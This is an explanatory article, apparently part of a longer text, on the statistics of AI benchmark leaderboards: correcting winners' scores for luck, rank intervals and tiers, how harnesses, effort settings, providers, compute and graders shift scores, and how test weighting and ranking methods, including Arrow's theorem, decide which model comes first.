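The formula assumes equal abilities and a known correlation. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the excess without either, from a table that gives every entry's result on every task. ("SOTA" stands for "state of the art", the usual claim for a record score.) Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software problems from 12 open-source projects. With N for the number of tasks, the method works as follows:

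1. Draw m tasks at random from the N, allowing repeats, where m is N to the power 0.9, rounded down. For 500 tasks, m is 268. Each drawn task comes with the results of all entries, which preserves the correlation between them.
2. Score every entry on the drawn tasks and rank the entries again.
3. Take the entry now in first place and subtract its score on all N tasks from its score on the m drawn tasks. The difference is the winner's excess in this draw, with the full benchmark standing in for the truth.
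4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), here 0.73, because scores on 268 tasks contain larger chance errors than scores on 500.
6. Subtract the result from the published top score.

The same steps give a correction for second place, third place and so on. Each correction applies to whichever model holds that place.

### Why an ordinary bootstrap fails at ties

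An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks with repeats instead of 268. That works for estimating the error in a single score, but it can fail for ranks when models are tied or nearly tied.

Suppose models A and B are equally good, and A finished ahead by one standard error of the gap through luck alone. On a new set of tasks, each would win half the time. But the bootstrap resamples the tasks on which A was lucky, so A's average lead across the resamples is also one standard error. The resampled leads vary around that average with the same standard error, so A wins 84% of the time. A bigger benchmark doesn't solve the problem, because lucky leads and resampling noise shrink at the same rate.

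Drawing fewer tasks adds noise but doesn't change the lead A got by luck. A's share of wins falls to 77% with 268 of the 500 tasks, and to 58% with 22.

Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, considered five equally good competitors, one of which happened to score one standard error too high. Its average place should be third, but the ordinary bootstrap put it at 1.95 and understated how much its place would vary. When they ranked 75 Australian schools by exam results, using resamples of about a third of the usual size made the intervals around each school's place 58% longer on average. They also proved that smaller resamples give the right distribution of ranks only if the true gaps between competitors are either clearly larger than the chance error or negligible beside it.

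Very small resamples, however, hide real differences. Xu and colleagues simulated two models with true success rates of 50% and 60% on 500 tasks. The better model came first in 97% of resamples of 268 tasks, but in only 81% of resamples of 41 tasks.

### Rank intervals and tiers

The same 5,000 resamples show how often each entry finishes in each place. An entry's rank interval is its range of places with the extremes cut off. Xu and colleagues use 80% intervals, which leave out up to 10% of the resamples at each end.

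They then group the entries into tiers, working down the list from the top. An entry joins the current tier if at least one place lies within its interval and the intervals of all the entries already in the tier. Otherwise, it starts a new tier. This stops a long chain of entries from forming one tier merely because each overlaps with its neighbour.

The February 2026 list for SWE-bench Verified had 173 entries, each a combination of a model and a harness. Two tied for the lead at 79.2%. The correction lowers both by 0.9 points, to 78.3%. The third entry drops by 0.6 points from 78.8%, so the leaders' advantage over it shrinks from 0.4 points to 0.1. In the resamples, the two leaders took first place 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third entry 26.4%. The leaders' rank intervals run from first to sixth place. The intervals of the next 11 entries also include sixth place, so 13 entries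 share the top tier.

The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Seven of the 13 increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. This comparison is rough because the estimate comes from the 2026 list. Each earlier record also contained some luck, which partly cancels when we subtract one record from the next. Still, an increase of half a point on 500 tasks is poor evidence that the new entry is better.

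Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks. The seven below cover the full range of corrections. They include the SWE-bench tests of software repair, customer-service scenarios (Tau2), requests in the style of real users (WildBench) and instruction-following tasks (LiveBench).

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Correction (points) | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
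| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 | 2 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.2% | 0.18 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 1.50 | 9 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 2.20 | 5 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 | 5 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 | 19 |

The correction exceeded one point on seven of the 14 benchmarks, and 12 of the benchmarks had more than one entry in the top tier. The two largest corrections were on the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks. The correction also depends on how far ahead the leader is. Tau2 Retail and Tau2 Telecom have the same numbers of tasks and entries, yet the correction for Retail was 12 times as large. The Telecom leader was far enough ahead to win 94% of the resamples, so luck had little influence on who came first.

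### Checking the correction on unused tasks

To check the method, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks into two halves, 200 times per benchmark. Each time, they ranked the entries on one half, corrected the scores, and compared them with the same entries' scores on the other half, which had played no part in choosing the winner. Before correction, the winner's average scores on the two halves differed by a mean of 2.38 points across the 14 benchmarks. The correction reduced this to 0.73 points. These errors are larger than those of the full benchmarks, because halving the number of tasks increases the excess by a factor of about 1.4.

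The correction worked less evenly on individual benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the error fell from 1.96 points to 0.18. On the LiveBench instruction-following tasks, where each half had only 25 tasks, it fell from 7.8 points to 3.2. On Tau2 Telecom and a pooled version of LiveBench, which both had a clear leader, the correction made the error slightly larger. Scores that had been 0.2 points too high ended up 0.4 and 0.6 points too low.

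A second check used 100 artificial benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench Verified, for which the true pass rates were known. The winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. The correction reduced this excess to 0.21 points, and an ordinary bootstrap reduced it to 0.46. The typical error in a single winner's score (the root mean squared error) fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55. The correction adjusts for the average amount of luck in first place, but a particular winner may have been more or less lucky than that. The corrected 78.3% is therefore a better estimate than 79.2%, but still uncertain by a point or two.

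### Are the assumptions safe?

The method treats tasks as independent, although tasks from the same software project may favour the same models. Xu and colleagues therefore tried two other ways of resampling SWE-bench Verified. One kept the mix of projects fixed, and the other moved all the tasks from a project up or down together. The correction for first place hardly changed: 1.12 points with the standard method, 1.20 with a fixed mix and 1.16 with whole projects. (The published 0.90 is lower because it averages the corrections for first and second place, which the two leaders share.)

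The tiers were much less stable. The top tier had 13 entries with the standard method and 12 with a fixed mix, but only four when whole projects moved together. Part of that drop may occur because the last method doesn't use the reduced sample size and so produces less noise. With only 12 projects, neither count is reliable. On Tau2 Telecom, grouping the tasks into their three types of customer problem raised the correction from 0.18 points to 1.05.

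The mathematical proof also assumes that the models in a tier are exactly equally good and that clear gaps separate the tiers. Xu and colleagues call this an idealisation, since real abilities are more likely to form a continuous range. In simulations of two models, the correction worked best when the models were close. With true rates of 50.0% and 50.5%, it reduced the winner's excess from 1.23 points to 0.22. With true rates of 50% and 60%, there was almost no excess to remove, but the correction still subtracted about 0.18 points, leaving the clear winner's score slightly too low.

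The resample size is also a matter of judgement. Xu and colleagues tried sizes from 12 tasks to 268, and the correction for first place on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 1.91 points down to 1.12. Their default gives the smallest correction, so the 0.9-point figure for the leaders is cautious.

### What a shared tier does not prove

Two entries in the same tier may not be equally good. In the simulation with true rates of 50.0% and 50.5%, the better model took first place in only 54% of resamples. A tier boundary also doesn't show that the entries on either side of it differ, because the last entry in one tier and the first in the next may have almost the same score. A paired comparison is the right test for any two particular models.

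The size of a tier also depends on how wide the intervals are. On SWE-bench Verified, the top tier grows from 13 entries with 80% intervals to 24 with 95% intervals and 29 with 99%. These intervals summarise the resamples, and the true places of some entries may lie outside them.

Statisticians have developed confidence sets for ranks that aim to provide such a guarantee. *csranks* (2024) describes a software package for calculating these sets and applies it to the PISA school tests. With about 95% confidence, the United Kingdom's true rank in mathematics is between 7th and 23rd. The package can also calculate wider sets that cover all the countries at once. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) develops versions meant to be valid for small samples too.

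*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty about a model's rank on one benchmark from the spread of its ranks across different benchmarks. A "rank interval" on a leaderboard of several benchmarks may describe the spread. More data narrows the uncertainty but not necessarily the spread, because a model can reliably rank first at coding and eighth at physics.

These methods correct only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for gains from repeated tuning on a public test. That luck remains even when the tasks are kept private. If a developer privately tests many variants and publishes only the best, the unpublished ones also count as entrants, even though they don't appear in the results table.

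Entries on SWE-bench Verified also use different harnesses. Both leaders used Claude 4.5 Opus, and so did an entry with a different harness that scored 2.4 points lower, a gap larger than the correction for luck.

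## Whether the models were tested under the same conditions

A benchmark score depends on the harness, the settings, the computers and the grader as well as on the model. A change in any of these can move a score by more than the gap between the leading models. Repeating the test under the same conditions doesn't remove this error, because they shift the score in the same direction every time.

Test conditions are more likely to differ between two leaderboards than within one. Artificial Analysis aims to test every model under identical conditions, with one harness per benchmark. If a reader compares one of its scores with a figure from a developer's launch announcement, the two results may come from different test conditions.

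### Harness

Epoch AI is a research organisation that runs many benchmarks itself. Its *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching harnesses on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15. Chance alone is unlikely to explain changes this large, since a score on the benchmark's 500 problems has a standard error of about two points.

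The effect was even larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's results in two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, the provider adapter, uses OpenAI's own features for managing memory.

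| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

GPT-6 Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

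OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol to explain why memory matters so much. After each action, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises a conversation when it grows too long. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

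Many reports of GPT-6 Astra's launch compared its score of 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the first score came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. When both models use the standard harness, Astra's lead is 55 points instead of 92. That is still a huge improvement, but a mismatch of this size could easily reverse the order of two models with close scores.

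### Effort setting

Claude Opus 5.5 led the index by one point at launch, but its own score varied by 23 points, from 35 at low effort to 58 at max effort. ITHome reports ranges of 29 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Each developer decides what "medium" or "max" effort means, so settings with the same name may not be equivalent. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.5 at medium effort matched Claude Opus 4.7 at max on an earlier version of the index, for about a quarter of the cost. Comparing models at maximum effort shows which can score higher regardless of cost, but readers who want to know which does more with the same budget have to compare settings that cost about the same per task.

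Sometimes a model's score at its highest setting is missing. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives an ARC-AGI-3 score of 30.2% at high effort only, because the testing period was short. The highest setting would not necessarily have produced the best score. GPT-6 Astra's best result in the adapter was at high effort, and in the standard harness it did worse at low effort than with no reasoning.

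### Prompt and sampling settings

Testers can run even a multiple-choice test in different ways. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each. Epoch AI compared four popular software packages for running it and found that they used different prompts and different default temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. The default was 0 in one package, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the fourth.

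Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures, and its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant with so few questions, and repeated runs of one configuration varied by about as much, so the result does not prove that configuration changes the score by six points. Epoch AI concludes that prompts typically have little effect on modern reasoning models in simple tests like this one, but can have a large effect when a model has to use tools over many steps.

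Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make results repeatable. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0.

Artificial Analysis uses a temperature of 0.6 for reasoning models unless the developer recommends another value, so reasoning models tested under its "identical conditions" may run at different temperatures.

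### Service provider

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define it, other companies can run it and sell access to it. Epoch AI tested several open models through many such providers and found that each model's scores differed between providers. The open model GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on GPQA Diamond with some providers and below 40% with others, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

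Faulty service caused part of that difference. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, returned empty answers, or cut answers off before their advertised limits. Epoch AI counted an answer as wrong if errors persisted after three retries, though it normally doesn't do this for published scores. In another case, the effort setting never reached the provider, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. New models had more of these problems than established ones, so scores from the first days after a release are less reliable.

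The software interface to a model can also affect its score. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, between its own interface and the standard one.

In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) began comparing providers' versions of open models with copies it runs itself. It lists bugs and quantization as causes of lower accuracy. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer digits, making it cheaper to run.

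### Computing resources

When a test requires a model to write and run programs, the score can depend on the computing resources available. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources, keeping the harness and tasks the same. With no resource limit, the pass rate was six points higher (p < 0.01) than at the strictest level, where the system shut down a task as soon as it used more memory than its specification allowed.

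Anthropic found that raising the limits to three times the specification reduced infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks but hardly changed the pass rate, because the model would have failed most of the crashed tasks anyway. Beyond that level, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while the pass rate rose by almost four points. The extra memory let the model solve tasks with methods that had previously been impossible.

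Resource limits can favour one model over another even when they apply equally to both. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of software libraries, and under tight limits they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Other models write the necessary mathematics from scratch, which takes far less memory.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leads under three points on such benchmarks until the testers have documented and matched the set-ups. It tested only its own models rigorously, so the size of the effect on other companies' models is uncertain.

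Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0, the version in the Artificial Analysis index. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach. Artificial Analysis follows the benchmark's time and resource limits, so they are unlikely to explain a gap between the leaders in its Terminal-Bench results.

### Failed runs

A test can also end without a usable answer, and the tester has to decide how to count it. A server crash isn't evidence of the model's ability, but a refusal or an answer that exceeds the length limit is at least partly caused by the model. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, most of the remaining errors are of this second kind.

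Leaving out tasks that fail to run can shift a score by several points. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems. Suppose a model solves 334 of 477 tasks, or 70.0%. Its score on all 500 would be 66.8% if it failed the other 23 and 71.4% if it solved them.

Artificial Analysis retries a failed request up to 30 times and then has a person review any question that still fails. It doesn't publish results that persistent service failures have distorted. If every available service for a closed model blocks a question, the model may lose credit, but the company considers this effect too small to matter.

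### The grader

An AI grader's verdicts can vary between runs, and the grader can also have consistent preferences. Ayyagari, who works at Google, measured both in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026). Ayyagari generated ten models' answers once and had AI graders judge them ten times at temperature 0, so any change in a verdict came from the grader. On two of the three benchmarks, the grader compared each answer with a fixed reference answer and chose a winner or declared a tie.

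The flip rate is the share of pairs of runs in which the grader's verdict differs, averaged over all answers. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so if a grader prefers the model's answer seven times and the reference three times, 21 pairs differ and the flip rate for that answer is 47%. The main grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an average flip rate of 4.9% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts. Most verdicts never changed, but among those that did, the flip rate was about 40%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an average flip rate of only 0.13%.

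To see how much of the ranking was uncertain, Ayyagari used a two-stage bootstrap. The first stage resampled the prompts, using the same ones for both models in a comparison. The second picked one of the ten verdicts for each prompt. A pair of neighbouring models counted as unresolved if the higher-ranked one stayed ahead in less than 95% of 20,000 repetitions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as grader, between four and six of the nine neighbouring pairs were unresolved, depending on the benchmark. Across all four graders, the range was two to seven.

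Ayyagari attributes these unresolved ranks mainly to the choice of prompts. When the prompts stayed the same and only the grading was repeated, Gemini 2.5 Pro put the same models in the top one, top three and top five all ten times. Some of its verdicts on individual prompts changed, but the changes largely cancelled out in the average.

The grader's inconsistency contributes at most half the flip rate, or about 0.025, to the variance of a single verdict. The total variance is 0.25 for a model that wins half its comparisons, so on 500 prompts a perfectly consistent grader would only lower the standard error from about 2.2 points to 2.1. The grader's share of the variance is larger for a model that wins nearly every comparison, because the total variance is smaller.

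Noisier graders affected the rankings. When the two Claude Sonnet models were the graders, the top three or top five changed in roughly half of the pairs of runs. Different graders also disagreed consistently, which repeated grading by one model can't reveal. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Sonnet graders ranked 18–29% of the model pairs on Arena-Hard in opposite orders. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself above the open model Qwen3-235B, a possible sign of self-preference. However, a length limit had cut off some of the Arena-Hard answers, and this affects the amount of disagreement.

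For the Artificial Analysis index, which model does the grading matters more than how consistently it grades. Artificial Analysis draws its AA-Briefcase graders from panels of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. On four other benchmarks, with a combined weight of 45%, the only AI grader is an OpenAI model. Any bias towards OpenAI's models was too weak to put them first, since Claude Opus 5.5 led three of the four at launch and a Meta model led the fourth. On two of the four, the grader's preferences also have little influence, because it mainly checks whether an answer matches the correct one. A small bias could still matter when the leaders are one index point apart.

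### The same set-up or the best one?

Testers disagree about whether it is fairer to give every model the same set-or to give each model the set-up that suits it best. ARC Prize says its standard harness allows a consistent comparison across companies, and argues that a future AI with general, human-like abilities should be able to solve the games with that harness. Epoch AI adds that adapting the harness to each model risks tuning the harness to the test. A company with more engineers could then gain points without a better model.

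OpenAI argues that a generic harness can leave out something a model needs. It trains its models to keep their private reasoning during a task, and its products work the same way, so removing that reasoning tests the model under conditions its users rarely encounter. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests confirmed that OpenAI's memory features make a very large difference. Using the same harness for every model can still favor a model whose training suits that harness better.

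A common harness shows which model does better with the same tools, which a company needs to know if it plans to run several models in its own software. The best set-up shows what a model can achieve with the tools its developer designed for it, which is more useful to someone buying the developer's finished product. Comparing one model's score in its best set-up with another's score in the common harness shows neither of these things. ARC Prize now publishes both results with separate labels.

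The Artificial Analysis index mostly answers the first question. In its two terminal benchmarks, which make up 25% of the score, every model works in mini-swe-agent without compaction, so the full record of its work stays in its context instead of being partly lost as in ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra scored one point below Claude Opus 5.5 at launch, but that doesn't show whether it would also trail if each model ran in its own company's coding product.

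### What a score report must state

Two scores are comparable only if their reports give enough detail to check the conditions:

- The benchmark version and the number of tasks the model attempted. Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions so that a change in the first number means testers must run the models again. A change in the second means they must regrade the saved attempts, and a change in the third leaves old scores valid.
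- The exact model, its effort setting, the provider and interface, and the test date.
- The harness and its version, the tools and step limits, and what happens to earlier reasoning and long conversations.
- The prompts, temperature and maximum answer length. Epoch AI publishes the code that defines its tasks for several benchmarks, so others can check these details directly.
- The time limit and computing resources. Anthropic recommends giving both the guaranteed amount of memory and the higher limit at which the system shuts a task down.
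- The number of attempts per task, and how many ended in errors or refusals and how the tester scored them.
- The grader, its settings and its instructions. Ayyagari recommends at least five rounds of grading, results from more than one grader, and a statement of which neighbouring ranks the data can separate.

If two reports differ on one of these points, rerunning one of the models under the other report's conditions will show how much the difference affects its score.

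## How the choice and weighting of tests decides the order

The people who run a leaderboard choose which tests to include and how much each one counts in the composite index, and reasonable people choose differently. When the leaders are a point or two apart, a different choice of weights can reverse their order, even if both models took the same tests under the same conditions.

### The gap as a weighted sum

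The gap between two models on a composite index is the weighted sum of their gaps on the individual tests:

gap = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

Here w is a test's weight (the weights sum to 1), and d is one model's score on that test minus the other's.

GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, from September 2026, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 47. The table breaks down this six-point gap using the test results Artificial Analysis (2026) reported for both models. It assumes that 100 rating points equal five percentage points on both rated tests, as they now do for AA-Briefcase.

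| Test | Weight | GPT-6 Astra's lead | Contribution to the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding made-up answers | 5% | 41 points | 2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 19 points | 1.9 |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 90 rating points | 0.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 9 points | 0.5 |
| AA-Omniscience, correct answers | 10% | 4 points | 0.4 |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | 4 points | 0.4 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (office tasks) | 10% | −45 rating points | −0.2 |

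These rows add up to about 5.7 points, so the four remaining tests, with 35% of the weight, contributed almost nothing. The largest contribution came from a component with a weight of only 5%, because GPT-6 Astra made up answers far less often than its predecessor. A test's influence on the order depends on both its weight and how far apart the models score. A test with a weight of 6% moves the gap between the leading models by at most 0.06 points if they all score within a point of one another.

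### Which weights reverse a lead

Suppose three models take three tests:

| Model | Coding | Science | Office work | Equal weights | Coding 50%, others 25% | Science 50%, others 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 54 | 54 | 60.0 | **63.0** | 58.5 |
| B | 56 | 70 | 54 | 60.0 | 59.0 | **62.5** |
| C | 60 | 60 | 63 | **61.0** | 60.8 | 60.8 |

Each model comes first under one of these weightings, and all three weightings are defensible. To find where the lead changes hands, let coding have weight w and split the rest equally between the other two tests. Model A's gap over model C is then

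12w − 6(1 − w)/2 − 9(1 − w)/2 = 19.5w − 7.5

This is zero when w is 38.5%, so model A beats model C when coding counts for more than that. The same calculation for models B and C gives 0.5 − 4.5w, which is zero when w is 11.1%. Model B therefore leads when coding counts for less than 11.1%, model C leads between 11.1% and 38.5%, and model A leads above 38.5%.

If all three weights can vary, each model leads under about a third of all possible weightings. A model leads under every weighting only if it is ahead on every test.

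There is also a quick way to see how fragile a lead is. Moving a share t of the weight from one test to another changes the gap by t times the difference between the two values of d. The smallest shift that erases a lead is therefore

smallest shift = gap/(largest d − smallest d)

provided the test that loses weight has that much to give. Model C leads model A by one point under equal weights. Its best result against model A is +9 in office work and its worst is −12 in coding, so moving 1/21 of the weight, or 4.8%, from office work to coding produces a tie.

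When version 5 launched, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by four points on FrontierCode 2.0 and trailed by four on Terminal-Bench-Science. If its index lead was exactly one point, Artificial Analysis would have to move 12.5 percentage points of weight from the coding test to the science test to erase it, cutting the coding test's weight from 15% to 2.5%. A smaller shift between other tests would be enough if the two models' scores differ more on those tests.

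### Three versions in five days

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In *GPT‑6 Astra*, Willison (2026) quoted Artificial Analysis' first assessment of the model, which put it level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis published version 4.2 of its index the next day and version 4.3 on 7 September.

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.2 | Version 4.3 |
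|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 57 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 55 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | about 51 | 47 |

The models had not changed. All the scores fell because the new tests were harder, so a score of 53 on one version can't be compared with a score of 61 on another. Rounding could account for almost all of the change between versions 4.2 and 4.3, but Claude Fable 5.1's lead shrank by at least three points from version 4.1.1 to 4.3.

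The next table shows what changed. The weights for version 4.1.1 are those Artificial Analysis (2026) announced for version 4.1 in June, and the rest come from its version history.

| Test | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.2 | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AA-Briefcase | – | 15% | 15% |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 14% | 5% | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | – | – | 5% |
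| Terminal-Bench | 16% (version 2.1) | 10% (version 2.1) | 10% (version 4.0) |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 6% | – | – |
| CritPt (physics problems) | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | – | 10% | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience | 12% | 15% | 15% |

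Version 4.2 moved 34% of the total weight. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that GPQA Diamond was saturated, meaning the best models scored too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. The company also wanted more realistic tasks and more private tests. It had planned the changes for version 5 and had held updates back to keep the index stable during major model launches, but decided the field was moving too fast to wait. It gave similar reasons for version 4.3.

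Some of the changes clearly helped GPT-6 Astra. Its seven-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 on GDP.pdf, a new test with a weight of 10%, was worth 0.7 index points. It also led by seven points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which was worth another 0.7. GDPval-AA, on which it did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, lost half its weight. But AA-Briefcase, which Claude Fable 5.1 led, became one of the two most heavily weighted tests in the index.

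The timing raised suspicions of favouritism, which Artificial Analysis denied. If the changes had favoured OpenAI's models in general, they should have helped GPT-5.6 Sol too, but its gap behind Claude Fable 5.1 grew from five points on version 4.1.1 to six on version 4.3. The new mix rewarded tasks that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor. This doesn't show whether any favouritism was intended, because a publisher that has seen a new model's results could choose tests that suit it. Fixing the tests and weights before seeing the results would remove that doubt.

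Even a minor revision to the tests can change a model's score by more than a typical lead. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI graders on three tests and updated the banking test. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

### Ranks and win rates

A leaderboard can avoid adding scores from different scales by using only the order of the models on each test. One method averages each model's ranks. Another calculates its mean win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons it wins across all tests and opponents. Both methods give the same order when every test ranks every model without ties. With either method, one unusual test cannot dominate the result. In the example above, model A's coding score could rise from 72 to 99 without changing any rank, while the equally weighted mean of its scores would rise by nine points.

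A drawback of ranking models by their wins is that a win by half a point counts as much as a win by 30. The order of two models can also depend on which other models are on the list. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example with nine tests, in which a fourth model joins three others. The first three are called P, Q and R here, and the fourth is called S.

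| Tests | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

Without S, P and Q each win 10 of their 18 comparisons and tie for first place. Adding S puts Q ahead, with 19 wins out of 27 to P's 16, because Q beats S on all nine tests and P beats S on only six. (The paper gives P 17 wins, but its rankings add up to 16.) The order of P, Q and R on each test stays the same.

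This also happens with real results. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked models on school and university subjects by accuracy, speed and answer length. On world history, Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 fifth among 15 models. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all the others, moved GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude 3 Opus. Such reversals occurred in 44 of 57 subjects.

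Majority voting between pairs of models avoids this problem, because only the two models' results decide the winner. But it may not produce a ranking. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Each model therefore lost to another by two votes to one. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Accuracy, speed and brevity often conflict, so cycles are probably rarer among tests that all measure ability.

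### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings can avoid all such problems. Applied to leaderboards, his theorem covers any method that takes rankings of at least three models from at least two tests and returns one overall ranking without cycles. The method must work for every possible combination of rankings. Arrow showed that it can't also meet all three of these conditions:

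- **Unanimity.** If every test ranks one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The overall order of two models depends only on how each test orders those two.
- **No dictator.** There is no single test whose order always prevails, whatever the other tests show.

Mean win rate fails the independence condition, as the example with P, Q and R shows. Majority voting meets all three conditions but can produce cycles.

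Gordienko and colleagues point out that real benchmarks don't produce every possible combination of rankings. Majority voting works, for instance, if the models can be lined up so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. They tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and this condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of them, or 41%. Whether the theorem is a problem therefore depends on the data, which a leaderboard's operators can check before choosing a method.

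The theorem doesn't directly apply to a weighted mean, because a mean uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Adding a third model doesn't change the gap between two others as long as their scores stay the same. The Artificial Analysis index has one partial exception, AA-Briefcase, which rates each model by comparing it with others. The company limits the effect by fixing each model's rating for the index when it adds the model.

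A mean counts a point on one test the same as a point on another. Zhang and Hardt note that a test with widely spread scores can therefore dominate the average, and that a mean gives the most credit for progress on tests where progress is easy. They demonstrated the problem by replacing some of a test's correct answers with random ones. This doesn't change which model is expected to do better, but it shrinks the gaps between models' scores. Randomizing half the answers roughly halves the gaps, which affects the ranking about as much as halving the test's weight. Such changes rearranged the top places on a public leaderboard of open models.

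Zhang and Hardt then measured this kind of instability in 18 collections of tests. They scored each collection's diversity from 0, when all its tests rank the models identically, to 1, when the rankings have nothing in common. They also searched for the irrelevant changes that would disturb the overall ranking most. More diverse collections were more sensitive to these changes, whether they averaged scores or used win rates. The sensitivity figures describe the worst case they found, so an ordinary revision would usually disturb the ranking less. Still, the breadth of an index that covers office work, coding, physics and general knowledge makes its order less stable.

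### Fitting one ability to many tests

Epoch AI's own composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index, uses neither fixed weights nor ranks. It assumes that each model has a single underlying ability and estimates that ability from whatever tests the model has taken. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach, which draws on item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers. In its common form, the expected score of a model with ability θ on a test with difficulty b is

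expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope a sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A computer fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once to match the known scores as closely as possible.

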